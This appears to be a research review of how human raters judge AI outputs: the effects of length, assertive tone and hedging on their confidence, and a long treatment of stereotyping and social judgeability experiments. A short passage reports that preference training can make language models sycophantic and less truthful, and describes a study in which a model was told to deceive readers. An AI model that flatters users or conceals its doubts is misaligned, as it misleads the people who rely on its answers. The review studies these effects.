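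Short explanations made people more confident than no explanation, and long ones made them more confident still. But the explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical test moderately favoured there being no difference. The pseudorelevant facts about Lisa had a similar effect. A long explanation of a physics problem is at least relevant, but a reader who doesn't know physics cannot tell whether it supports the answer.

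In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that crowdworkers also gave higher quality scores to longer responses, up to the point where the responses began to repeat themselves. This was a correlation, and longer answers may be better because they contain more useful material. Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, showed the same question with explanations of different lengths, so length itself must have caused the difference in confidence.

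### Assertive wording

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone makes raters miss factual errors. They had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, and added hidden instructions to some of the prompts. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another to be cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked which outputs contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

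| Style of output | Outputs in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers wrongly marked the most errors in the cautious outputs and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong, which makes it more surprising that crowdworkers found more errors in them.

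The researchers' own figures are rough. They checked 300 outputs for each type of error, about 60 per writing style, and they concede that their judgements were not strictly unbiased. Still, a difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for small samples to explain.

Crowdworkers could have found many of these errors by searching Google or Wikipedia, as they were instructed to do. But they earned £0.60 for checking two outputs for seven or more types of error. At the typical rate of about £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes per pair. Hurried raters may see no reason to search when an answer sounds assertive. Raters were not asked how confident they were, so this explanation is a guess, and the results are evidence of missed errors rather than overconfidence.

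People also let their general opinion of an output influence their judgement of its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though switching the prompt doesn't make a statement false. A rater may decide first that an answer is bad and then find fault with its facts. Raters could likewise overlook factual errors in an assertive answer that makes a good first impression.

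Single scores for overall quality make the problem harder to see. A separate group of crowdworkers rated outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever they considered important. Their scores fell most when a model refused a reasonable request, and much less when the output contained a factual error or misrepresented the prompt. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, though the researchers could not determine whether assertiveness raised the scores or good answers sounded more assertive. A developer who looked only at such scores could mistake an assertive but unreliable model for a good one.

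### A penalty for hedging

If raters reward confident wording, phrases such as "I'm certain" should be more common in the outputs they choose. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) checked this by counting expressions of certainty and uncertainty in the chosen and rejected texts of four public preference datasets, including OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

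Expressions of certainty were slightly less common in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%), and so were expressions of uncertainty (4.47%, compared with 5.02%). In direct comparisons of pairs, raters preferred hedged texts 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty and 9% less often than plain statements. They also preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty, and found that a reward model trained on these datasets also penalised hedging.

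An AI system can mislead people by leaving out its doubts, because a plain statement can sound confident. In an experiment by the same researchers, 25 online participants saw difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on plain openings almost 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but on hedged openings only about 10% of the time.

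This also helps reconcile the two studies of tone. The assertive outputs in Hosking and colleagues' experiment differed from the cautious ones in overall manner, and may not have contained phrases such as "I'm certain". Crowdworkers missed more errors even in the outputs with no added instruction than in the cautious ones. Both studies are consistent with raters being suspicious of hedging and accepting everything else.

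It is less clear whether the penalty for hedging is a bias. When Zhou and colleagues put exam questions to nine language models, answers with expressions of uncertainty were correct 32% of the time and answers with expressions of certainty 53% of the time. If the preference datasets follow the same pattern, raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were wrong. The researchers did not compare texts that were identical except for the hedge. One of the four datasets also consists of synthetic comparisons, so its labels may not reflect human choices. The differences are also small, since about 95% of both the preferred and the rejected texts contained no expression of uncertainty.

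However, even a small penalty for hedging could discourage useful caution. If one answer about ibuprofen says the drug is "probably fine, but it depends on your other medicines" and another says only that it is fine, the hedge is the most important part of the first answer. A rater who marks that answer down for vagueness teaches the reward model to prefer the one that leaves out the risk.

### Agreement with the reader

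Raters may also favour sycophantic answers, which agree with what the user already believes. According to Hosking and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that optimising a model for human preferences can make it more sycophantic and less truthful.

The paper's main experiments used natural prompts, but for its human study the researchers explicitly instructed the model to deceive its readers, as Wen and colleagues point out in a footnote. The human study can therefore show that people fall for a well-written sycophantic answer, but not how often an ordinary assistant would write one.

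### From chat users to paid raters

The people in these studies had different jobs, and most of them were not producing preference labels.

| Study | Who judged | What they did | What the study recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 45 hired and screened evaluators | Judged one output at a time within 3 or 10 minutes | Accuracy, false acceptance, and confidence distorted by the bonuses |
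| Steyvers and colleagues | 301 online participants | Estimated the chance that an answer was correct | Stated confidence, compared with the accuracy of the answers |
| Hosking and colleagues | Crowdworkers with perfect approval records | Marked errors in two outputs side by side, or scored their quality | Missed errors and quality scores |
| Zhou and colleagues, datasets | Mostly raters who had labelled data for AI developers | Chose between outputs | Choices |
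| Zhou and colleagues, experiments | 25 online participants in each | Relied on an AI system or put off the question | Reliance |

The best evidence on confidence thus comes from people in the position of chat users. Only the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined consist of actual preference labels, and that evidence includes no measure of confidence.

Paid raters have advantages that should make them more accurate than the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study. They can often look things up, whereas the people judging trivia answers were told not to. Many have written guidelines and practice. They also see two answers at once, so they can check the points where the answers disagree. The participants received a flat fee of $5 or $8, so they earned nothing extra for thinking carefully.

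These advantages may not help much when the question is hard and the deadline is short. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had training and the source text, and earned more for correct judgements, yet they still accepted many wrong outputs. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers saw two outputs together and could search the web, but missed most of the errors that the researchers found. When paid raters can't check the substance, they therefore probably react to length and tone much as chat users do. How overconfident this makes them is harder to predict, because practice and guidelines could raise confidence as well as accuracy.

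Another difference is feedback, since raters who never find out whether their labels were right cannot learn from it as participants did in a further experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Participants played 50 rounds of the capital-city game and learned after each round whether relying on the AI system had been the right decision. When the system hedged only its wrong answers, it took them about 20 rounds to learn almost perfectly when to trust it. In another version, the system was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Participants made the best decision in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the remaining 30, even though the system's wording had by then become a reliable guide to whether it was right. People who started with a system that hedged five correct answers recovered fully, reaching 98% in the later rounds.

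All of these studies used models that are now several generations old, and better models change the measurements even if raters stay the same. A rater who is 90% confident in every answer is badly overconfident if the model is right 55% of the time, but perfectly calibrated if it is right 90% of the time. A study that reported only calibration would show a great improvement with the better model, even though she accepts every wrong answer from both. The better model's mistakes would probably also be harder to find.

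## Does a false impression of knowledge make people stereotype more?

In the 1990s, psychologists at the Catholic University of Louvain tested whether people stereotype more when they wrongly believe they know something about a person. They falsely told some participants that they had unknowingly picked up information about a stranger. Those participants then described the stranger in line with a stereotype, while participants who were not told this refrained from doing so. The experiments tested social judgeability theory, the theory that people judge others when they feel entitled to, and that believing they are informed makes them feel entitled. The participants judged people, not AI outputs, so the results apply to raters only by analogy.

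### The rule against judging by group alone

A stereotype can come to mind without affecting what someone says. For example, a woman who hears that her new neighbour is an archivist may picture a quiet man but still refuse to call him quiet before meeting him. In their book chapter *Meta-Cognition in Stereotypes and Prejudice*, Yzerbyt and Demoulin explain this restraint by the rules people follow when they judge others.

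Most people think it is improper to judge an individual by a stereotype. When they notice that a stereotype might be influencing them, they check whether their judgement is sound and whether others would accept it. One widely shared rule is that people shouldn't judge someone without relevant individuating information, which is information about that person rather than the group.

To follow this rule, people have to work out whether they have such information, and they can get this wrong. Yzerbyt, Leyens and Corneille (1998), in *Social judgeability and the bogus pipeline*, start from the fact that people have limited access to their own mental processes. The idea that the neighbour is quiet may feel the same whether it came from a conversation with him or from the word "archivist". People therefore rely on signs about their information, which the theory calls meta-informational cues, such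 as having heard that they learned something about him. If the cue is false, people trace their impression to the wrong source and repeat a stereotype while believing they are describing the man.

The argument assumes that people want to avoid stereotyping, but their reasons differ. Yzerbyt and Demoulin describe work by Plant and Devine that distinguishes personal conviction from social pressure. People who act against their own convictions feel guilty, while people who fail to meet social expectations feel angry and threatened by how others may react. The social pressure also depends on the group, since norms condemn stereotypes of African Americans far more than stereotypes of child abusers.

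Some people may not need a false impression of knowledge to stereotype, because they already treat the group label as information about the person. Essentialism is the belief that members of a group share a deep and unchanging nature. To someone who believes this, a person's group seems to explain what they are like. Yzerbyt and Demoulin cite a 2008 study by Williams and Eberhardt, in which people who thought of race as biological were more likely to endorse stereotypes of African Americans than people who thought of it as social. If the theory is right, a false impression of knowledge should make less difference to people with essentialist beliefs, because they are less hesitant to begin with.

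In a related theory, Crandall and Eshleman's suppression-justification model, people have a stronger motive. They suppress a prejudice because society condemns it, the suppression creates tension, and they look for a justification that lets them express the prejudice without blame. Yzerbyt and Demoulin illustrate this with a 1979 experiment in which non-disabled participants chose whether to watch a film next to a disabled person or a non-disabled one. When the film was the same, participants chose to sit next to the disabled person slightly more often. When the films differed, they almost never did, presumably because they could claim to prefer the other film.

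According to social judgeability theory, people can stereotype without a hidden wish of this kind. Someone with no feelings about archivists may still stereotype one if she thinks she has evidence about him. This makes the theory more relevant to people who judge conscientiously and have nothing against the group.

### The archivist and the comedian

In the main test of the theory, Yzerbyt, Schadron and colleagues (1994, *Social judgeability*) told participants that the study was about how daily activities affect social judgement. Participants first learned a person's occupation and almost nothing else. Half were told the person was an archivist, which suggests an introvert, and half were told the person was a comedian, which suggests an extravert.

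Everyone then did a dichotic listening task, in which a person hears a different recording in each ear and attends to only one. Afterwards, the experimenter told half of the participants that the ear they had ignored had received information about the archivist or comedian, although the recording contained nothing about either. The other half went straight on to the last part, in which all participants answered questionnaires about their impression of the person.

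Participants who knew only the occupation didn't judge. Those who believed they had also received the hidden message gave stereotypical answers, describing the archivist as more introverted and the comedian as more extraverted. Both groups had the same information, so the difference must have come from what the experimenter told them.

However, telling people that they have received information about someone also hints that they should now have an opinion, and that hint could explain the effect of the experimenter's claim. A second experiment tested this by leading some participants to believe that the hidden message was about the person, and others that it was about the person's social category.

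If participants were only responding to the hint, both claims should have led them to judge. But those who thought they had heard about the category held back as much as people who had received no message, while those who thought they had heard about the person made more extreme judgements and were more confident in them. So the effect depended on participants believing that they knew something about this particular individual, not just on feeling informed.

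The second experiment links a false impression of knowledge to both confidence and stereotyping, but does not show that confidence causes stereotyping. The supposed message could have produced each separately, or people could have felt surer because their judgements were more extreme. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to raise confidence without suggesting that participants had received information about the person.

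It is also unclear whether participants changed their minds about the archivist or only became willing to say what they already thought, because a rating near the middle of the scale can mean "he is about average" or "I can't tell". The theory mainly concerns willingness. It assumes that participants had the idea of a quiet archivist from the start, and that the false message removed a reason for not expressing it.

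The experiments also do not show that the stereotypical answers were wrong. The archivist had no real personality to compare them with, and archivists may be somewhat more introverted than comedians. Participants were wrong about the source of their judgement. This matters because people who think they are using facts about an individual have no reason to ask whether the stereotype fits him.

### What the lie detector changed

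The participants might still have been trying to please the experimenter. Perhaps they knew they had no real impression of the archivist but thought a good participant should report one, so they based one on the stereotype.

Yzerbyt, Leyens and Corneille examined this possibility with a bogus pipeline, in which researchers lead participants to believe that a machine can detect their true opinions. Participants who invent an impression out of politeness should then stop, for fear of being caught.

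The original result appeared again when the machine was used. People who believed they had unknowingly received information about the person still felt more entitled to judge and gave more extreme answers, so they seem to have sincerely believed in their impressions.

Participants also stereotyped more when they thought the machine could read their opinions than when there was no machine. Without it, some of them had apparently toned down their answers to look unprejudiced. This fits Plant and Devine's distinction, because a person who avoids stereotypes only under social pressure has less reason to do so if she thinks her real view will come out anyway. Experiments without such a machine may therefore underestimate how much people stereotype.

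In another experiment, the same researchers removed every mention of judging people from the instructions. The false message had the same effect as before, but participants without information were even less inclined to judge. Telling participants that a study is about how people form impressions thus seems to encourage them to form one, regardless of what they know.

The lie detector makes it unlikely that the participants were deliberately pretending, but they may have been more reasonable than they look. An experimenter they had no reason to distrust told them they had heard something about a man. When he then seemed introverted to them, it was sensible to suppose that the impression came from the recording. Their mistake follows from the experimenter's lie, so people who feel informed for some other reason may not make it.

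This limits what the experiments imply about other kinds of false knowledge. The easy geography quiz described earlier made people think more highly of their own knowledge, but it gave them no reason to think they knew anything about a particular person. The result of the category message suggests that this kind of confidence would not lead people to stereotype an individual, although the Louvain experiments did not test this.

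### Blank questionnaires and accountability

The same research group found a similar pattern in judgements about people's attitudes. Suppose a researcher orders a student to write an essay against euthanasia. Readers tend to assume that she opposes euthanasia, even though the essay is weak evidence of what she thinks. Psychologists call this the overattribution bias.

Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999), in *Judgeability Concerns*, asked whether people would make this assumption without seeing the essay. They gave 80 Louvain undergraduates a booklet about a student who had been required to write against either euthanasia or the closing of British coal mines. Each booklet said the essay was part of a study, either on personality or on social and economic background, and included a sample questionnaire from that study without any answers. One personality item read "When I have a problem,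 it helps me to share it with other people", and one background item asked about monthly income.

The group had previously found that people explain views on euthanasia by personality and views on mine closures by social background. So in half of the booklets, the study seemed suited to explaining the writer's opinion, although the blank questionnaire contained no information about the writer. Half of the participants answered anonymously, while the others expected to justify their answers to a research director in a recorded interview.

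Participants estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 1 (totally against) to 13 (totally in favour). The instructions told them to circle the midpoint, 7, if they felt unable to answer. Lower averages therefore indicate that participants were readier to assume the writer meant what the essay said:

| Essay topic and type of study | Anonymous answers | Answers to be justified |
|---|---|---|
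| Euthanasia, personality study (suited) | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Coal mines, social background study (suited) | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Euthanasia, social background study (unsuited) | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Coal mines, personality study (unsuited) | 4.9 | 5.6 |

The two lowest averages came from anonymous participants who had read about a suited study. A blank questionnaire seems to have made them feel they knew what sort of person the writer was. Participants who expected to justify themselves were more cautious, probably because they thought about their evidence and realised they had none.

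Corneille and colleagues concluded that the bias disappeared when the study was unsuited or the participants were accountable. It would be safer to say that the bias shrank, since every average in the table is below 7. The low figures for the coal mines may partly reflect a belief that most people opposed closing them.

Accountability had less effect when people had real material in front of them. In further experiments, participants who received the essay itself still assumed that the writer believed it, unless they were accountable and had also read about an unsuited study. An essay someone was told to write is weak evidence of their opinion, but accountable participants could apparently cite it to defend their judgments.

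These experiments support the idea that people express a judgement when they feel entitled to it, but they concern attitudes, and the writer did not belong to a stereotyped group. The samples were also small, with only ten people for each average in the table. The published test of accountability implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points within groups, so the average difference of 1.05 points between anonymous and accountable participants was about half a standard deviation. If that is the true effect size, an exact replication with another 80 students would find a statistically significant difference slightly less than 60% of the time.

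### Evidence that people can read either way

Outside the laboratory, people seldom lack information entirely. More often they have ambiguous information, and a stereotype can influence how they interpret it. Yzerbyt and Corneille, in *Cognitive Process*, describe a 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross in which participants watched an ambiguous video of a girl taking school tests. Those who had heard that she came from a poor background judged her performance to be much worse than did those who had heard that her family was wealthy.

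The video could have contributed to this in two ways. It gave participants something to cite, so they could feel they were judging the girl and not her family. It also showed behaviour that they could interpret to fit their expectations. If she hesitated before answering, for example, one viewer could see confusion and another could see careful thought.

In five studies of interpretation, Dunning and Sherman (1997) showed that stereotypes affect what people assume about details a description leaves open, such as what exactly someone did or what caused it. People make these assumptions as they take in the information, before they would consider whether they are entitled to judge. In one study, participants who scored low on a measure of modern sexism were just as likely to fill the gaps with gender stereotypes as those who scored high.

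Good intentions may therefore not prevent stereotyping, because a person can honestly report that she judged only what she saw when the stereotype has already affected what she saw. The hidden message in the archivist experiment, however, had no content that participants could misread, so it could only have changed whether they felt entitled to answer. The video combines the two processes, so it is weaker evidence for social judgeability theory in particular, although it is closer to how people usually judge each other.

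People can also stereotype more without feeling especially well informed. Yzerbyt and Corneille cite Bodenhausen (1990), who found that "morning people" relied on stereotypes more when they made a judgement late in the day, and evening people did so early in the day. Tired people presumably have less energy to examine the details of a case. So if a group stereotypes more than expected, the possible causes include fatigue and the way its members read ambiguous evidence, as well as a false impression of knowledge.

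### One laboratory's theory

The evidence for social judgeability theory is old and comes mostly from the people who proposed it. According to UCLouvain's *Publications* page for Vincent Yzerbyt, the group's main papers on the theory appeared between 1991 and 1999, and he is an author of every follow-up described here. All of these papers predate the spread of preregistration in psychology. Researchers who preregister a study publicly commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before they collect data. Without that commitment, readers cannot easily tell whether the researchers predicted a pattern or noticed it afterwards.

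The 1998 paper repeated the experiment under two new sets of conditions, which is useful even though the same research group ran it. But repetition within one group cannot rule out that the result depends on something particular to that laboratory, such as how convincingly the experimenters lied. Participants must believe that an unattended ear can take in facts about a stranger, and students today may be more suspicious of such claims.

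In Texas, Gill and colleagues adapted the same trick into a sham subliminal interview, which also made people more confident. This suggests that the effect of a false belief in hidden information is not limited to Louvain. But the experiment was small and measured confidence, not stereotyping. It supports the claim that a sham message makes people feel informed, but the evidence that this feeling makes them stereotype more still comes from the original group.

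The choice of stereotype also matters. Calling an archivist introverted is mildly unfair at worst, and few people would feel ashamed of it. People might need a stronger excuse to express a stereotype about race or religion, so a vague claim about a hidden message might not be enough. But they would also be holding back more to begin with, so an excuse that worked could have a larger effect. Experiments on occupations cannot show which of these is right.

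Together, the experiments make a good case that falsely believing they have information about someone can lead people to stereotype that person. They don't reliably show how large the effect is or how often it occurs in ordinary life.

### When facts weaken a stereotype

Real information about a person often makes people rely on stereotypes less, which seems to contradict the Louvain results. A little probability shows why it should. Suppose someone believes that 80% of archivists are introverts, and learns a fact $F$ about one of them. The odds that he is an introvert ($I$) and not an extravert ($E$) change as follows:

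$$\frac{P(I \mid F)}{P(E \mid F)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(E)} \times \frac{P(F \mid I)}{P(F \mid E)}$$

The odds that the man is an introvert start at 4 to 1, a chance of 80%. If he goes to parties every weekend, and this is four times as common among extraverts as among introverts, the odds fall to 1 to 1, a chance of 50%. If it is eight times as common, the chance falls to 33%. A telling fact about the man can therefore outweigh what the person believed about archivists.

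If the fact is equally common in both groups (he has two sisters, say), the odds should stay at 4 to 1, but people often make a weaker prediction. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described this in 1981 as the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. The archivist with two sisters seems more like an individual and less like a typical archivist.

The effect does not always occur. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that it depends on whether the extra information makes the person seem typical of the group. Hearing that the archivist has a large tattoo might weaken the stereotype, while hearing that he wears a cardigan might strengthen it, even if neither fact is related to introversion.

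A useless fact can weaken a stereotype, yet a message that did not exist made people use one. This is partly because people in the two kinds of experiment start from different positions. Dilution can only weaken predictions that people are already willing to make from the group. In the archivist experiment, people who knew only the occupation held back from judging, so the false message could hardly have made them stereotype less. The version of the experiment that did not mention judging people showed that willingness to judge depends partly on the situation.

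*The base rate principle and the fairness principle* (Cao and Banaji, 2016) distinguishes two principles that could explain these starting points. Someone who follows the base rate principle uses her beliefs about the group and puts the chance that the archivist is an introvert at 80%. Someone who follows the fairness principle treats him like anyone else until she knows more. People can draw on both principles, and Cao and Banaji's measures allowed for this. In these terms, the false message in Louvain moved people from fairness towards base rates, although they thought they were relying on facts about the man they were judging.

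The effect also depends on what the information contains. A real fact makes people feel entitled to judge and gives them something other than the stereotype to base their judgement on. The false message had only the first effect, so participants felt free to describe the archivist but had only the stereotype to go on. Ambiguous evidence, such as the video of the schoolgirl, falls in between because it has content, but that content can be interpreted to fit the stereotype.

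The Louvain group treated dilution as part of the same subject. *Social judgeability and the dilution of stereotypes* (Yzerbyt, Leyens and Schadron, 1997) examined how dilution depends on the kind of information people receive and the order in which they receive it.

In the Texas experiment, pseudorelevant facts about Lisa made students more confident in their opinions of her but did not make those opinions more extreme. The facts may have made students feel better informed, as the false message did in Louvain, but her description gave them no obvious stereotype to apply. If she had belonged to a group with a reputation for being unkind, the same facts might have led students to rate her as less kind, or they might have diluted the stereotype, and the theory alone does not predict which.

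Even an informative fact about a person reduces stereotyping only if people use it. Yzerbyt and Corneille report that people pay more attention to individuating information when they have the motivation and mental capacity to process details. People who already feel well informed may see no need for the effort, so a false impression of knowledge could also increase stereotyping by keeping them from looking for facts that would weaken it. The archivist experiment could not show this because it gave participants no opportunity to look for such facts.

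Stereotyping can also persist because people never test their assumptions. Cox, Xie and Devine (2022) argue this in *Untested assumptions perpetuate stereotyping*, which compared what people learn when feedback confirms their stereotypical assumptions, contradicts them or is absent. Someone who judges the archivist by stereotype and never meets him will not find out whether she was right, and may be just as ready to judge the next archivist the same way.

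## Do stereotypes shape raters' labels, and does felt knowledge make it worse?

People with different views of a social group tend to label texts about it differently. The evidence comes mainly from hate-speech and toxicity labels, where a rater judges one post at a time, and much less from choices between two AI outputs. It is unknown whether a false impression of knowledge makes raters stereotype more. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have given raters of AI outputs such an impression and then measured whether they favoured stereotypical outputs.

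### Views of a group and hate-speech labels

For *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,228 American adults and kept the 857 who showed they understood a definition of hate speech. Participants rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals, on friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. The researchers averaged the first three ratings into a warmth score and used the fourth as a competence score. The participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, as hate speech or not.

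Participants who thought a group more competent labelled more of the posts about it as hate speech. Each extra point on the eight-point scale was associated with 3.0% more hate labels, or about 23% more between the lowest and highest ratings. Someone who would otherwise label three of the seven posts as hateful would, on average, label less than one more. Perceived warmth made no detectable difference. Participants also disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups they considered less competent.

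The researchers suggest that people overlook attacks on groups they think little of. That may be true, but the study found only a correlation, and people who rate a group as intelligent may also differ from others in their politics or in whom they know. The groups included communists and liberals, and a low opinion of the typical liberal is partly a political opinion. Davani and colleagues also chose posts on which earlier raters had disagreed. Stereotypes can affect labels most when posts are ambiguous, so the effect is probably smaller on posts that are plainly hateful or harmless.

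An earlier version of the paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), says the Gab posts were first labelled by 18 research assistants with thorough in-person training, who produced 91,967 labels for 27,665 posts. Nobody had measured their stereotypes, so the researchers used a large body of English text to estimate how closely the word for each group is associated with words for competence. Posts that mentioned groups more closely associated with competence were less likely to get a majority label of hate speech, the opposite of the pattern among the untrained participants.

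The researchers attribute this to the trained raters not seeing such groups as targets of hate. It is at least as likely that Gab users attacked those groups less often. The posts about each group differed, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the raters' beliefs from the effect of the posts' content. The survey of 857 adults is stronger evidence because people with different beliefs labelled the same posts.

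### Racist beliefs and toxicity ratings

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured prejudice more directly. In the first of its two studies, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords. The raters then answered questionnaires about their own attitudes, including one on racist beliefs, defined as denial of racial inequality or resentment of racial minorities.

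Participants who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so questionnaire scores accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. High scorers rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. White and Black participants did not differ detectably in how offensive they found these posts.

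The second study was closer to ordinary labelling. The researchers divided 571 posts among 173 people so that six people rated each post. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings for racism, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. However, an automatic detector had picked out the dialect posts, and some also contained swearing or slurs.

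The large correlation is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it looks, because the questionnaire and the rating partly measure the same belief. In one of the anti-Black posts, the writer complains of not getting government benefits "just for being white". Someone who has said on the questionnaire that racial inequality doesn't exist will probably see nothing racist in this.

The dialect posts are better evidence of stereotyping, despite the small correlation. One is about spending the last three dollars on flowers and a gift card. A rater who calls that post racist can hardly be reacting to its content, and Sap and colleagues suggest that such raters associated the dialect with Black people. But the raters did not see the same posts in standard English, so we can't tell how much of each rating was due to the dialect.

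### Stereotypes and differences of opinion

Two raters can disagree about a joke without either of them stereotyping anyone. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) treats disagreement on subjective questions as information about what different people think, which developers lose when they average the labels. A rater whose group is the joke's target may also notice something that others miss.

Even similar people disagree a great deal. In *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society*, Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues (2023) asked three raters whether 285 machine-written texts about New Zealand's ethnic groups presented the person positively, negatively or neutrally. The raters were all men aged 20 to 40 with at least a master's degree, yet all three agreed on only 96 of the texts. One text describes a white New Zealander as "very nice", then mentions that the family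 has been in contact with the police since "the incident". One reader could take this as praise and another as a hint of crime. The labels alone do not show whether either reader relied on a stereotype.

Raters can also agree because they share a stereotype. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), crowdworkers looked at how AI agents with different demographic identities behaved in everyday scenes. Some objected to a pattern as stereotyping, while others thought the same pattern was realistic. A rater who finds a stereotype believable has no reason to report it, so if all the raters on a project find it believable, their labels will agree.

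Researchers can tell a stereotype from an opinion by keeping the text fixed and changing only the writer's group. If a rater prefers the more restrained of two condolence letters when both are signed by a man, but not when the same letters are signed by a woman, she is judging by gender. This test only works when the writer's group doesn't affect the quality of the text. A slur can be friendly when members of a group use it among themselves and hostile when an outsider uses it, so a rater who considers who is speaking is reading it correctly. Neither Davani and colleagues nor Sap and colleagues ran this test.

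Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions on which they have no view, or form one on the spot from whatever cues the task offers. Some labels therefore express neither an opinion nor a stereotype. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A rater without a settled view is probably the easiest to sway with a stereotype, but the order of the answers may sway her just as easily.

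### Evidence from choices between texts

No study appears to have shown raters two outputs, varied the gender or ethnicity of a person named in them, and recorded how the raters' choices changed. Such a study would be the most useful one for preference labels. The closest evidence comes from factorial surveys, in which researchers describe invented people, vary attributes such as gender or religion, and ask respondents to judge each person.

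*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared people with eleven language models in surveys of this kind. In one about discrimination against LGBTQI+ people, the human respondents judged trans women and trans men less favourably than other men, with regression coefficients of −0.21 and −0.20, and judged women slightly more favourably (0.09). Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, often favoured marginalised groups. The human results show that a described person's group can change how people judge that person. But a rater may dislike a character without thinking the story about her is worse written.

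More experiments have varied what readers believe about a text's author, but they compare humans with AI systems rather than one social group with another. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose between literary passages written by a human and an AI system. They picked the AI passage about 48% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the researchers swapped them. Some labels also named a celebrated author, Queneau, so part of the shift may reflect his prestige. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) found the same tendency in more ordinary tasks such as rephrasing. Readers could not tell the human text from the AI text, but they preferred whichever was labeled "Human Generated".

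Without source labels, the pattern is less clear. According to *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), annotators generally preferred human writing when they could recognise it and otherwise leaned towards machine text. This does not show that recognition changed their preferences, because people who are good at recognising human writing may also have different tastes.

The experiments with swapped labels show that beliefs about the author can shift readers' choices between the same texts by more than ten percentage points. This makes it plausible that beliefs about the author's ethnicity or gender would matter too, though perhaps less, because many people would be ashamed to prefer writing by men but can openly prefer human writing.

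Judging a response by its dialect comes closer to social stereotyping. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), participants compared a chatbot that wrote standard English with one that used African American English or queer slang. Some preferred the standard chatbot because it seemed more professional or reliable. They may have been applying a stereotype about people who speak a dialect to a machine. Others preferred it for reasons unrelated to beliefs about a group, such as finding standard English easier to understand or thinking that a chatbot doesn't really understand the culture it is imitating. Some preferred the slang because it felt warmer.

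### From the laboratory to the labelling task

The Louvain experiments in the previous section suggest how felt knowledge could make these effects worse. If something in the task makes a rater feel informed about a person she knows almost nothing about, she may mistake a stereotype for an impression of that person and choose the output that fits the stereotype.

*Discipline and Label* (2024) points out that data workers categorise people they have never met, who may live in distant societies. The rest of the argument, that stereotypes shape raters' labels and that feeling informed makes this worse, is untested in preference labelling. *Cognitive Science*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists open questions about raters' confidence, the time they take and whether discussion helps them, but none about stereotypes or a false sense of being informed. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal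 and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the cognitive and social properties of the judgements used in training "remain strikingly under-examined". In related work, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions shift what raters reward, and they offer five testable predictions but no data.

One weakness of the argument is that a preference label forces a choice. The uninformed participants in Louvain could stay near the middle of the scale, but a rater usually has to pick an output even if she has no idea which is better. Nobody knows whether raters then pick at random or fall back on the stereotype. Feeling informed could make them stereotype more if they would otherwise pick at random, but it can add little if they already rely on the stereotype.

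Raters also compare texts, not people. A rater comparing two reference letters may look at their length and tone without asking what the candidate is like. A stereotype about the candidate can affect her choice only if she thinks one letter is better because it suits him.

Many prompts, such as the ones about the median function and ibuprofen, describe no particular person to stereotype, but raters may imagine someone anyway. In *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026), three participants attributed a gender to an AI agent that communicated only in text. This shows that it happens, but three people are too few to show how often.

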